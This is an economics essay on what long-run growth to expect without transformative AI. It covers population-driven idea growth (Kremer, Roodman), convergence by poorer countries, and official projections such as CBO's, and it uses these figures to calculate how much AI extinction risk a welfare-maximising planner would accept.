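Growth has sped up before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. If whatever caused that acceleration still operates, a baseline of 1 or 2 percent growth a year could be too low, even without advanced AI.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains the acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows whenever income rises above a subsistence level, so better technology increases the population rather than income per person. Together they imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size.

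Kremer's figures roughly fit this until the 1960s. World population was 170 million in the year 1 and grew by about 0.06 percent a year after that. The growth rate was 0.25 percent after 1500, 0.8 percent after 1900 and 2 percent in the 1960s, when there were 3 billion people. The growth rate then began to fall.

Kremer also compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the regions' ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Five regions make a small sample, though, and Eurasia may also have started with more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

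### Roodman's random model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the same idea to world output and adds chance. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ (here a rate of depreciation, usually negative) allows for what wears out or gets lost. B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth. If B is zero, growth is constant on average. If B is positive, growth rises with output, and without shocks a large enough economy would reach infinite output on a definite date. The shocks carry forward, so an epidemic that delays one invention also delays those that depend on it. The model therefore gives a range of possible histories.

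Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman puts B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The model gives a 50 percent chance that output becomes infinite by 2047 and makes it almost certain that it eventually does. Other choices of data move the median date to 2041 or 2060. Much of the ancient data is guesswork, but raising or lowering the old figures by their margins of error changes the date by only a few years.

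Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output. Growth might rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might collapse after destroying natural resources it needs. A baseline without transformative AI rules out the first possibility but not the second.

The model also fits recent history poorly. It underestimates growth during the industrial revolution, and since 1960 the position of world output within the model's predicted range has fallen steadily. Without shocks or depreciation, growth in this kind of model equals 1/(B × T), where T is the number of years left until output becomes infinite. This gives a rough estimate of 6.5 percent a year for 2019, when T was 28, but the doubling of output since 2000 works out to only 3.7 percent a year.

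A further difficulty is that the welfare models use growth per person, while for most of history nearly all growth was in the number of people. In Roodman's data, average income rises from $400 a year in 10,000 BCE to only $566 in 1500. When he fits the model to income per person instead of total output, income in the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. The long acceleration is therefore weak evidence about future living standards.

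In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke, according to Roodman's summary for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where he worked. World population is now a little over 8 billion and growing much more slowly than in 1960.

### How the feedback broke

Davidson dates the break to about 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

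Any number of people can use the same idea, so doubling the number of workers and machines is enough to double output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it. Growth could therefore keep accelerating while extra output led to more workers, machines and ideas. Once extra output stopped leading to more workers, it added only machines and ideas. Each extra machine adds less to output than the last unless the number of workers also grows, and new ideas get harder to find.

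Could the increasing difficulty of research have ended the acceleration by itself? Kremer's more general model helps to answer this. In it, the growth rate of population is proportional to

population^(1 − land share × β),

where the land share is the fraction of income that goes to landowners and β is the same exponent as in the idea production function. With β at 3, the twentieth-century estimate, and a land share of 10 percent, the exponent is 0.7, so growth would still have accelerated if births had kept following income. The exponent falls to zero only when the land share reaches a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate even for a poor farming economy. Davidson reaches the same conclusion from several other models. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he adds that models with diminishing returns to research can explain both the old acceleration and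 its absence since 1880.

Other researchers doubt that there was one continuous feedback. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* cites radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions. If growth rose in a few distinct episodes, a smooth curve fitted to them is little help in predicting growth over the next century. Roodman conceded in reply that the episodes may all be in the past. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration.

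Past episodes of growth don't rule out another acceleration, however. Hanson (2000) models history as a sequence of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and suggests that output in the next phase might double within days or weeks. He extrapolates from very few past transitions. It is also hard to see how people could run an economy that doubled within days, so this forecast too seems to need something like advanced AI.

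### Explosive, steady or slowing growth

Davidson compares three futures: explosive growth (world output growing more than 30 percent a year), steady growth at the frontier, and a gradual slowdown. He thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of the past century or so. Population growth is now slowing, so he expects income growth to slow too unless advanced AI arrives. He puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent, but he calculates this from the chance that advanced AI is developed and the chance that it would cause explosive growth.

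Davidson found steady growth surprisingly hard to justify. In most theories that produce it, growth explodes or fades away unless one number has exactly the right value. A 2020 model by Pietro Peretto avoids this problem. In his model, research gets more productive as technology advances, which would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms keep entering and spread research effort more thinly. Davidson found it implausible that the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. The model still made him slightly more inclined to expect steady growth.

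### Untapped researchers

Without AI, the largest source of additional ideas is people who could do research but don't. The OECD countries have about 1.4 billion people, and China and India together have about twice as many. If all frontier research came from the OECD, and China and India then reached the same number of researchers per person, the research workforce would roughly triple. With λ at 1 and β at 3 in the idea production function, technology would eventually be 44 percent more advanced than otherwise. If every country reached the OECD's rate, the workforce would grow about sixfold and the gain would be 80 percent.

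These are upper limits, because China already does a lot of research. Kremer suggests that research productivity rises with income, so poorer countries would have to get richer before much of the remaining gain could happen.

Rich countries waste talent as well. The economists Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the United States would have about four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families became inventors at the same rate as white men from rich families. A fourfold increase in research effort worldwide would eventually raise the level of technology by 59 percent. Removing barriers in the United States alone would raise it by less, because the country does only part of the world's research and the additional inventors might duplicate some of what others find.

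The next table shows how such increases would affect growth over time. The first row is the abrupt slowdown from earlier, in which ideas now add 1 percent a year to income and the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year. The other rows add extra researchers gradually over fifty years. All the figures are new calculations.

| Extra research effort, phased in over 50 years | Growth in 25 years | Growth in 50 years | Growth in 75 years | Growth in 150 years | Income in 150 years (today = 1) |
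|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.5 percent | 0.4 percent | 2.3 |
| Twofold | 0.9 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.6 percent | 0.4 percent | 2.8 |
| Fourfold | 1.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.8 percent | 0.5 percent | 3.4 |
| Tenfold | 1.5 percent | 1.8 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.5 percent | 4.6 |

Even a tenfold increase in the number of researchers doesn't bring growth back to 2 percent. It offsets part of the slowdown while the number is rising, and growth then falls back towards a third of a percent. This is a level effect, meaning that it leaves people permanently richer but doesn't permanently raise the growth rate, although the temporary boost to growth could last for most of a century.

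For ideas alone to produce 2 percent growth, research effort would have to double immediately and then grow by 6 percent a year. After 75 years it would be 180 times its present size. With a constant population, the share of people doing research would have to rise from 0.1–0.2 percent to 18–36 percent.

### Better institutions and more able people

If reforms to research institutions, such as changes to funding, publishing or patents, made every researcher twice as productive, the effect would be the same as doubling the number of researchers. Growth would rise permanently only if institutions kept improving at a constant percentage rate, or if a reform slowed the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Halving β from 3 to 1.5, for example, would double long-run growth from a third to two thirds of a percent a year, but there is little evidence that any reform has done this.

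Biological enhancement might do more, because it could in principle continue from one generation to the next. If embryo selection or genetic engineering made each generation of researchers 35 percent more productive than the last, with 30 years between generations, effective research effort would grow by an extra 1 percent a year. That would add only a third of a percentage point to long-run growth. The first enhanced children would also need two or three decades to grow up and train, so the technology could have little effect on growth before the second half of the century. If there is a limit to human ability, or to how far people are willing to alter it, enhancement too would have only a level effect.

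Davidson mentions that artificial wombs, genetic engineering or a change in behaviour could in principle restore the old link between output and population. But people grow up slowly, which limits the strength of this feedback. If every couple had six surviving children, population would grow by about 3.7 percent a year, which would support growth of only 1.2 percent a year in income per person. He also lists whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human mind on a computer. Such copies could multiply as fast as factories built computers, but they would automate nearly all work, so they don't belong in a baseline without transformative AI.

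### How much weight does an upward break deserve?

Without transformative AI, the chance that growth per person at the frontier exceeds 2 percent a year for several decades this century is probably about one in ten. This is a judgement, since the number can't be determined from data. Philippon's estimate of how often new technological eras begin implies a higher chance, but it includes any era that AI might start. Other sources could raise growth, but most would have to work unusually well just to offset the expected slowdown.

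Economists who forecast growth would probably assign a lower probability to a large break from trend. In a survey that Davidson describes, every expert gave at least a 90 percent chance that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year to 2100. But they rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, and the survey did not cover less likely outcomes.

Roodman and Hanson would probably assign a higher chance to faster growth without advanced AI. Roodman argues that giving his model even a little weight in a conventional forecast makes expected future output infinite. That would matter a great deal to someone who maximised expected output, but much less in a welfare model where utility has a ceiling. With γ at 2, a planner who is certain of 1 percent growth without AI accepts an extinction risk of up to 7.3 percent. If there is instead a one in ten chance of 4 percent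 growth, the cutoff falls to 6.8 percent. Even if that one in ten chance were of infinite income tomorrow, the cutoff would fall only to 6.3 percent.

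## How much does catch-up by poorer countries add to world growth?

The growth models mostly use American figures to measure what people would lose by waiting for AI, but extinction would kill everyone, and only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. Most of the rest are poorer, so faster growth would be worth more to them. But many can also expect their incomes to grow faster than Americans' without transformative AI, as their countries catch up.

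### The catch-up equation

Economists usually describe catch-up growth with the equation

growth = frontier growth + speed × ln(frontier income / own income),

where the speed of convergence is the share of the gap, measured in logarithms, that closes each year. There are two main reasons to expect such a pattern. A country with few roads and machines gains more from each additional one, and copying a technology is usually cheaper than inventing it.

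For a country at a tenth of frontier income, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two incomes is 2.3. At a convergence speed of 2 percent a year, the country grows 4.6 percentage points a year faster than the frontier, and at 0.7 percent it grows 1.6 points faster. This extra growth shrinks as the gap closes. At the higher speed, the country would reach about a third of frontier income after 35 years, and its extra growth would have halved to 2.3 points. At the lower speed, reaching a third would take about a century.

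After 75 years, the country would have only 60 percent of frontier income at the higher speed and 26 percent at the lower one. In *Prosperity Within Limits?*, Chancel, Mohren and colleagues (2026) construct a scenario in which every country reaches the same income by 2100. It requires growth of 3 to 4 percent a year in the poorest regions and almost none in the richest, where people choose to work much less. They offer it as a way to reconcile equality with limits on global warming, not as a forecast.

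The 2 percent speed comes mostly from studies of conditional convergence, which compare countries after allowing for differences in characteristics such as schooling, investment and institutions. A poor country with bad schools may not catch up with rich countries, because it is converging to a lower level of income. A baseline for world growth therefore needs either an estimate of unconditional convergence, in which poor countries grow faster on average whatever their other characteristics, or a forecast of how those characteristics will change.

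### Have poor countries been catching up?

For most of modern history, poorer countries fell further behind. Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio of income between the richest and poorest countries grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) uses average growth per person by decade to show that the pattern then changed. It classes countries below about 8 percent of the American income level as low-income and those above about a third of it as high-income.

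| Growth per person, percent a year | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Middle-income countries | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| High-income countries | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The share of low-income countries that got poorer over a decade also fell, from 42 percent in the 1980s to 16 percent in the 2010s. American income per person was almost 30 times India's in 1990 and 9 times India's by 2017.

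Estimates suggest that poorer countries are catching up slowly. Patel and his co-authors found convergence of 0.425 percent a year across 124 countries between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, half the gap would close in about 170 years. Kremer, Willis and You (2021) used ten-year periods in *Converging to Convergence* and found divergence of 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, but convergence of 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. The samples differ slightly, since Patel's group left out oil producers and countries with fewer than a million people, while Kremer's group left out only very small countries and those almost entirely dependent on natural resources.

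Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for much of the slow pace of convergence. Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, found a convergence speed of 0.62 percent for 155 countries after 2000, but 1.5 percent without sub-Saharan Africa. Outside that region, more than half of the convergence between rich and poor countries came from physical capital and schooling, and the rest from productivity. The poor countries in the full sample, most of them African, narrowed the productivity gap almost as fast but did not catch up in capital relative to output.

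Some of the narrowing came from slower growth in rich countries. Patel and his co-authors found that average growth there fell by about half a percentage point after the mid-1990s, a smaller change than the rise in poor and middle-income countries. This matters for a world forecast because a slowdown in rich countries narrows the gap without adding to world growth.

Economists still disagree about whether these two decades mark a lasting change. In *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?*, Johnson and Papageorgiou (2020) looked at the past fifty years and concluded that developing countries as a group had made no progress in closing the gap. This is compatible with the table, since two good decades may not make up for three bad ones. Much of the dispute about the past therefore depends on the choice of starting date, but it remains unclear which period is a better guide to the future.

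Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina made a more fundamental objection to the assumption that all countries approach the same long-run income level. When they let each country approach its own level, they found that countries close at least 10 percent of the gap each year. If those levels are fixed, most poor countries are already close to theirs and will not catch up much further. Kremer and colleagues accept the estimate but reply that the levels have been moving closer together since 1990, as schooling, policies and institutions in poor countries became more like those in rich ones. This explains the recent past well, but it means that future catch-up depends on schooling, policies and institutions in poor countries continuing to improve.

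### Has catch-up stalled?

Catch-up showed signs of weakness before the pandemic. Fiaschi and Johnson (2025), in *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita*, studied output per worker in 102 countries from 1970 to 2019. For each period, they asked what the distribution of income would eventually look like if countries kept moving up and down it as they did then. The movements of 1970–1995 would have led to two groups, one rich and one poor, while those of 2000–2010 would have led to a single group. They found some evidence of a return to two groups after 2010.

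The years since 2019 have been worse for most poor countries. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), published in June, says that developing economies other than China and India are on course for nearly a decade of lost convergence. *The global economy in five charts* (2026), also from the bank, forecasts that by 2028 these economies as a group will have gained no ground on rich countries since the start of the pandemic. The World Bank (2026) reported in January that about one in four developing economies was poorer per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019.

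However, China and India have more than a third of the world's people, and both are still catching up. Lee (2026), in *Keun Lee points out that emerging markets were once closing in*, uses International Monetary Fund data to show that Chinese income per person rose from 29.2 to 33.5 percent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, and Indian income from 10.4 to 13.6 percent between 2016 and 2026. Over those periods, both countries outgrew the United States by about 2.7 percent a year, although Lee calls India's progress slow because it gained only 0.3 percentage points a year. The catch-up equation uses proportional gaps, and on that measure India was closing its gap at 1.3 percent a year and China at 2.4 percent. Brazil fell from 30.8 percent of the American level in 2011 to about 26 percent in 2019 and has stayed there.

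Catch-up has therefore stalled for many countries but not for the average person in a developing country. In January, the World Bank forecast that income per person in developing economies would grow by 3 percent in 2026 (BusinessDay 2026), about a percentage point below the 2000 to 2019 average but still faster than in rich countries. The bank has since lowered its forecast for total growth in these economies from 4.0 to 3.6 percent, largely because war in the Middle East raised energy prices, but a shock of that kind is weak evidence about growth over the next fifty years.

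### What could slow it further

China will contribute less to world growth as it gets richer. The World Bank expects its total growth to slow from 5.0 percent in 2025 to 4.2 percent in 2026 and attributes this to declining potential growth. The catch-up equation predicts some slowing, because at a given catch-up speed a country's extra growth falls by more than half as it moves from a tenth to a third of frontier income. *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM), puts China's share of world output at about a fifth, so this slowdown alone would take almost 0.2 percentage points off world growth. India is growing faster but produces only 8.5 percent of world output, which is too little to make up the difference yet.

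Debt is a more direct threat to the poorest countries. The external debt of developing countries rose by 5.5 percent to a record $9.4 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank's *Developing Countries' External Debt Surges to Record $9.4 Trillion* (2026). Countries poor enough to qualify for the bank's cheapest loans paid an average of 8.2 percent on new debt to private lenders, the highest rate since 1989, according to The Irish Times' *Debt of poorest countries hits record $9.4tn, World Bank reveals* (2026). For developing countries as a whole, repayments and interest between 2022 and 2025 exceeded new financing by $436 billion. If sub-Saharan Africa has mainly lacked capital, as Verma's results suggest, expensive borrowing makes it harder for the region to catch up. Debt can be restructured, though, as it was after earlier crises, and it is more likely to delay the poorest countries'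 catch-up by a decade or two than by a century.

The economist Dani Rodrik has a longer-lasting worry, which he calls premature deindustrialisation. Countries that industrialised early moved much of their workforce from farms into factories and only later into services. *Economic Convergence and the Great Recession* (pstblog, 2018) explains that many poorer countries are now losing factory jobs before they get rich, so the old route may no longer be open to them. Rodrik also found in 2012 that productivity in manufacturing converges unconditionally, even where whole economies do not. If so, a country with fewer factory workers gets less of this automatic catch-up. But India has recently gained on the United States about as fast, in proportion, as China has, with a much smaller manufacturing sector. Rodrik's argument is a reason to expect slower catch-up in Africa and South Asia, but not to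 expect none at all.

### From countries to the world average

How much catch-up adds to world growth depends on how countries are weighted. At market exchange rates, the World Bank expects world output to grow by 2.8 percent in 2027. Its forecast is 3.4 percent at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods equally everywhere. This gives more weight to poor countries, which are growing faster, because a given income buys more there. The IMF also expects 3.4 percent, with 1.8 percent in advanced economies and 4.4 percent in developing ones, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026).

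These figures are for total growth, and populations also grow faster in poor countries. After a rough allowance for this, faster growth in developing countries adds about one percentage point a year to world growth per person when measured at purchasing power parity, and about half a point at market exchange rates. A welfare model should use purchasing power parity, because welfare depends on what people can consume.

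A simple model gives a rough idea of how long catch-up would keep adding to world growth. Suppose 15 percent of the world's people have an average income of 75 percent of the American level, 45 percent are at 30 percent, and 40 percent are at 10 percent. The average American is then about three and a half times as rich as the average person worldwide, which is roughly right. If all three groups approach the American level and their population shares stay fixed, catch-up adds the following to growth in world income per person.

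| Speed of convergence | Added to growth now | In 25 years | In 75 years | World income in 75 years (without catch-up = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.5 points | 1.6 |
| 2 percent | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.6 points | 2.5 |

Slow catch-up adds less to world growth at first, but its contribution hardly fades this century. With 2 percent growth at the frontier, a catch-up speed of 0.7 percent would give average world growth of about 2.6 percent a year over 75 years. If frontier growth slowed to 1 percent, the world would grow at about 1.6 percent. The lower catch-up speed is closer to the evidence for the world as a whole, though it may still be optimistic for the richest group. Germany, Japan and Britain have all lost ground to the United States in recent years, according to Lee. But leaving that group out would reduce the initial contribution of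 catch-up by only about a tenth.

Population shares won't stay fixed, however. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 15 percent of the world's people and, on United Nations projections, will have roughly a third by 2100. If its income per person stays at a fifth of the average elsewhere, this shift would lower the world average by 16 percent over 75 years, reducing growth by about 0.24 percentage points a year. World income per person would then fall slightly even if income per person grew by 0.2 percent a year in every country.

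African catch-up could offset the effect of the changing population mix. At a catch-up speed of 0.7 percent, the net effect would still lower growth in the world average by 0.13 percentage points a year. At 2 percent, the two effects would roughly cancel out. More births in poor countries lower the average without making anyone already alive poorer, so a welfare model shouldn't treat that fall as slower growth in people's incomes. Tracking each group's income separately avoids this mistake.

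### How much risk would poorer people accept?

In Jones's formula with a utility curvature of 2, people who consume less are less cautious about AI. The utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to the American level today. A year of life is worth 2.5 times yearly consumption to someone who consumes half as much as an American, compared with 6 times for an American. If baseline growth is 2 percent, AI growth is 10 percent and the effective discount rate is 2 percent, the poorer person's total welfare is 300 without AI and 333.3 with it. The poorer person's extinction-risk cutoff is therefore 10 percent, about twice the 4.9 percent for an American.

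If this person's country instead grew by 5 percent a year without AI, welfare without AI would be 321.4 and the cutoff would fall to 3.6 percent, below the American one. But 3.6 percent is a lower bound, because catch-up growth fades. If it grew by 5 percent for ever, the country would overtake the United States in 23 years and keep growing faster than the frontier. A country at half of American consumption would need a convergence speed of more than 4 percent to grow by 5 percent even at the start. The next table replaces permanent fast growth with the catch-up equation and assumes that consumption grows at the same rate as income. Its figures are also new calculations, except for the first and last rows for half of American consumption, which are worked out above.

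| Growth without AI | Cutoff at half of US consumption | Cutoff at a fifth of US consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent, no catch-up | 10.0 percent | 27.0 percent |
| Catch-up at a speed of 0.7 percent | 8.6 percent | 19.0 percent |
| Catch-up at a speed of 2 percent | 7.1 percent | 11.8 percent |
| 5 percent for ever | 3.6 percent | 9.7 percent |

Catch-up changes the acceptable risk most for the poorest people. For those who consume a fifth as much as Americans, the faster catch-up speed cuts it by more than half. But in every row where growth fades to the frontier rate, poorer people would still accept more risk than Americans.

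All of these figures assume that AI would raise everyone's growth to 10 percent at once, but poor countries may have to wait. Even for ordinary AI, the World Bank expects developing countries' gains to depend on better digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. If AI raised growth only to 5 percent for people at a fifth of American consumption, the cutoff with fast catch-up would drop from 11.8 to 2.4 percent, because the baseline would already give them nearly as much. If they also caught up with the faster-growing AI frontier, the cutoff would instead rise to 14.0 percent.

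The formula gives absurd results for people who are poorer still. Below one seventh of American consumption, 7 − 1/c is negative, so a year of life counts as worse than death. India's average income, at 13.6 percent of the American level, is just below that. This result is not evidence of how Indians value their lives, because it comes from extending a curve fitted to American behaviour far beyond the range of incomes it was fitted to. Logarithmic utility avoids the problem. For someone at 13.6 percent of American consumption, it gives a cutoff of 44 percent without catch-up and 33 percent with catch-up at a speed of 2 percent, compared with 36 percent for an American. Whether poorer people should accept more risk than Americans can then depend on how fast they would catch up anyway.

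### Averaging incomes or averaging welfare

To get a single cutoff for the world, a modeller has to combine these groups. The convergence studies don't show how to weight them. They count every country equally, so India has no more influence on the estimated speed than Jamaica. Output weights, which give world growth, have the opposite bias, towards large economies. The IMF warned in October 2026 that only 32 countries account for 95 percent of global growth, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). People in the remaining countries hardly affect the world figure, though extinction would kill them too. If each life counts equally, the modeller should weight the groups by population.

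The cutoff also depends on whether the modeller averages consumption or welfare. Suppose half the world's people consume as much as Americans and half consume a fifth as much. Average consumption is then 0.6 of the American level. With 2 percent growth for everyone, putting that average into the formula gives a cutoff of 8.3 percent. Calculating welfare for each half and then averaging gives 15.4 percent. The second figure is right for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare. Extra consumption is worth less to the rich, so their higher consumption can't make up for what the poor lack. With a curvature of 2, average utility is the same as if everyone consumed a third as much as Americans do.

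Catch-up by the poorer half lowers the cutoff again, to 11.6 percent if the catch-up speed is 0.7 percent and to 8.2 percent if it is 2 percent. The 8.2 percent figure is close to the 8.3 percent that came from averaging incomes and ignoring catch-up, but only because those two errors happen to nearly cancel out.

Inequality within countries has the same effect. *Growing Pains?*, a comment on the work of Kremer and his co-authors, points out that countries converged while inequality within them was rising, and concludes that convergence is less good news for the world's poor than it seems. In a country whose average consumption is half of America's, the cutoff with 2 percent growth is 10 percent if everyone consumes the average, but 16 percent if half the people consume 0.8 of the American level and half consume 0.2. A model that uses national averages therefore understates how much risk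 a planner would accept for faster growth, if the poor share in that growth.

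## What growth do governments and international bodies project?

Governments forecast growth to work out whether they can pay for pensions, health care and interest on their debts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes 30-year budget forecasts for the US Congress. Its 2026 projections show total output growing by an average of 1.7 percent a year, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, and by only 1.5 percent at the end of the period. Because the population will also grow slightly, output per person would rise by about 1.5 percent a year. That is half a percentage point less than most models of AI and extinction risk assume.

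### How economists build a projection

Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed 22 sets of global projections. Most of them start from the same equation,

output per person = A × k^α × H^(1−α) × (L/P),

where A is total factor productivity, k is capital per worker, H is the average worker's skill, L/P is the share of the population that works, and α is capital's share of income, usually about a third.

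Forecasters first estimate the size of the workforce by taking population figures, typically from the United Nations, and estimating how many people of working age will have jobs. Goldman Sachs, for example, assumes that people will work longer as they live longer. To measure workers' skill, most forecasters use average years of schooling and extend a recent trend. The accounting firm PwC extended the trend of the previous two decades, which is questionable for countries where schooling has levelled off.

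Forecasters then project capital by assuming that some share of output is invested each year, often one that drifts towards a long-run average, and subtracting the capital that wears out. Over several decades capital tends to grow at about the same rate as output, so this step seldom determines the result.

Finally, they choose a growth rate for productivity, which the equation does not determine. Suppose the labour force grows by 0.3 percent a year, productivity grows by 1 percent, and capital keeps pace with output. Output per worker then grows by 1.5 percent and total output by 1.8 percent. If the population also grows by 0.3 percent, output per person grows by 1.5 percent too. All of that growth per person comes from the assumed productivity trend and the investment it encourages. Half a point more productivity growth would add three quarters of a point to growth in output per person.

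CBO uses much the same method. CBO (2025) describes a growth model in the tradition of Robert Solow, who treated technology as coming from outside the economy. The model combines the labour force, capital and productivity to estimate potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce. A separate model then adds booms and recessions.

Treating technology this way leaves out the effect of population on new ideas, which is central to semi-endogenous theory. Liu and McKibbin mention one exception, a projection by Lee and Song in which technology depends on the size and skill of the workforce. Most official projections include the effect of ageing on the number of workers but not its possible effect on invention.

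### The current American figures

The next table converts total growth to growth per person. CBO earlier projected that the US population would grow from 350 million in 2025 to 372 million in 2055, or about 0.2 percent a year. Growth per person in the last column is therefore 0.2 points lower than total growth. Immigration has fallen since that projection, so the gap may now be smaller. The figures for potential output come from CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The White House (2026) published its own forecast with its budget and compared it with forecasts from Federal Reserve officials and Blue Chip, a panel of private forecasters.

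| Forecaster and measure | Date of forecast | Period | Total growth, percent a year | Growth per person, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, potential output | February 2026 | 2026–2030 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| CBO, potential output | February 2026 | 2031–2036 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| CBO, actual output | 2026 | 30 years to 2056 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Federal Reserve officials, median | September 2025 | 2026–2036 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
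| Blue Chip panel | October 2025 | 2026–2036 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| White House | November 2025 | 2026–2036 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

All the forecasts except the White House's are close to one another, partly because they use similar methods and data. CBO attributes the slowdown after 2030 to slower growth in output per worker.

Total growth was faster in the past partly because the workforce grew faster. A chart in the Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026) shows the potential labour force growing by around 2.5 to 3 percent a year in the 1970s, with a mostly downward trend since. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), an independent university forecast, projects that American fertility will settle just below 1.6 children per woman and that deaths will outnumber births from the mid-2030s.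 A smaller workforce does not by itself make the average person poorer, but ageing does so modestly, because it lowers the share of people who work. CBO expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036, which lowers growth per adult by less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

If growth per person were 1.5 percent a year, Americans would be 57 percent richer after 30 years, compared with 82 percent at 2 percent. In Jones's model, lowering permanent growth from 2 to 1.5 percent raises the extinction-risk cutoff from 4.9 to 5.9 percent, assuming a utility curvature of 2, an effective discount rate of 2 percent and AI growth of 10 percent. Mistaking CBO's 1.7 percent for growth per person would give a cutoff of 5.5 percent.

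Even a 30-year projection covers only 45 percent of the weight of all future welfare at an effective discount rate of 2 percent, and 6 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. If growth were 1.5 percent for 30 years, the cutoff would be 5.6 percent with 2 percent growth afterward, 6.4 percent with 1 percent growth, and 8.1 percent with stagnation. CBO's figures help with the first part of the path, but they can't be used to determine which of these growth rates would follow.

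### Projections with longer horizons

Few forecasts go much further. Of the 22 global projections in Liu and McKibbin's survey, nine stop at 2050 and only five reach 2100, including three that economists made for climate research. The Social Security Administration projects US growth 75 years ahead to assess the pension system, and its 2024 projections ran to 2098.

Liu and McKibbin found general agreement among existing projections that world economic growth per person will keep slowing because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stalled gains in education. The projections are similar for rich countries but vary much more for poor ones. They also made their own projections to 2050, using a model that links industries and countries through trade and investment. Most other forecasters project each country separately and treat its economy as a single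 industry.

Governments and international bodies distinguish forecasts from baselines. A short-run forecast is an attempt to predict what will happen. CBO (2026), for example, aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes if the law stays the same. Long-run baselines usually leave out major technological breakthroughs and political upheavals, because although some are expected, no one can say which. Such a baseline is a convenient starting point for an AI model because it excludes transformative AI by design. But it also excludes breakthroughs that would happen without AI, so it may somewhat underestimate growth in a world without transformative AI.

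The OECD updates its long-run projections every two or three years. The latest edition, *OECD global long‑run economic scenarios* (2025), covers more countries than before and revises the method for projecting how fast poorer countries catch up in productivity. Its main purpose is to compare the cost of moving to low-carbon energy with the benefit of avoiding climate damage.

Liu and McKibbin describe the method of the 2023 edition, which ran to 2060. For employment, it followed each generation through its working life, so that the higher employment of younger women carried forward as they aged. Public investment returned to its average share of output for 2015–2025, and private investment depended on interest rates and trend growth. The efficiency of labour grew roughly according to

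growth = 1 percent + 2.4 percent × ln(US efficiency / own efficiency) + momentum.

The momentum term is the difference between a country's recent trend and what the rest of the formula predicts for it. It fades over time, until only the distance to the United States matters. In the United States that distance is zero, so growth in output per worker settles at 1 percent a year. The projected slowdown comes from the assumed long-run rate of technological progress, which the model does not explain.

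The formula gives optimistic projections for poor countries. A country with a quarter of American efficiency should grow by 4.3 percent a year. If it has recently grown by only 2 percent, its momentum term starts at minus 2.3 points and then fades, so a history of failing to catch up slows its growth only temporarily. At a catch-up speed of 2.4 percent, and ignoring momentum, the country would reach 66 percent of American efficiency after 50 years. At 0.7 percent, which is closer to what poorer countries have recently managed in income per person, it would reach 38 percent. All the other projections in the survey also assume some convergence in technology or productivity, even though poor countries' record of catching up is mixed.

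Long-run projections can also overstate gains in welfare when they convert incomes at market exchange rates, because forecasters who use these rates usually expect the currencies of growing poor countries to strengthen. The Japan Center for Economic Research assumes that a 10 percent rise in a country's relative income brings a 3.5 percent real appreciation. The country's relative income in dollars then rises by about 14 percent, although its people can buy only 10 percent more. Projections at purchasing power parity avoid this problem.

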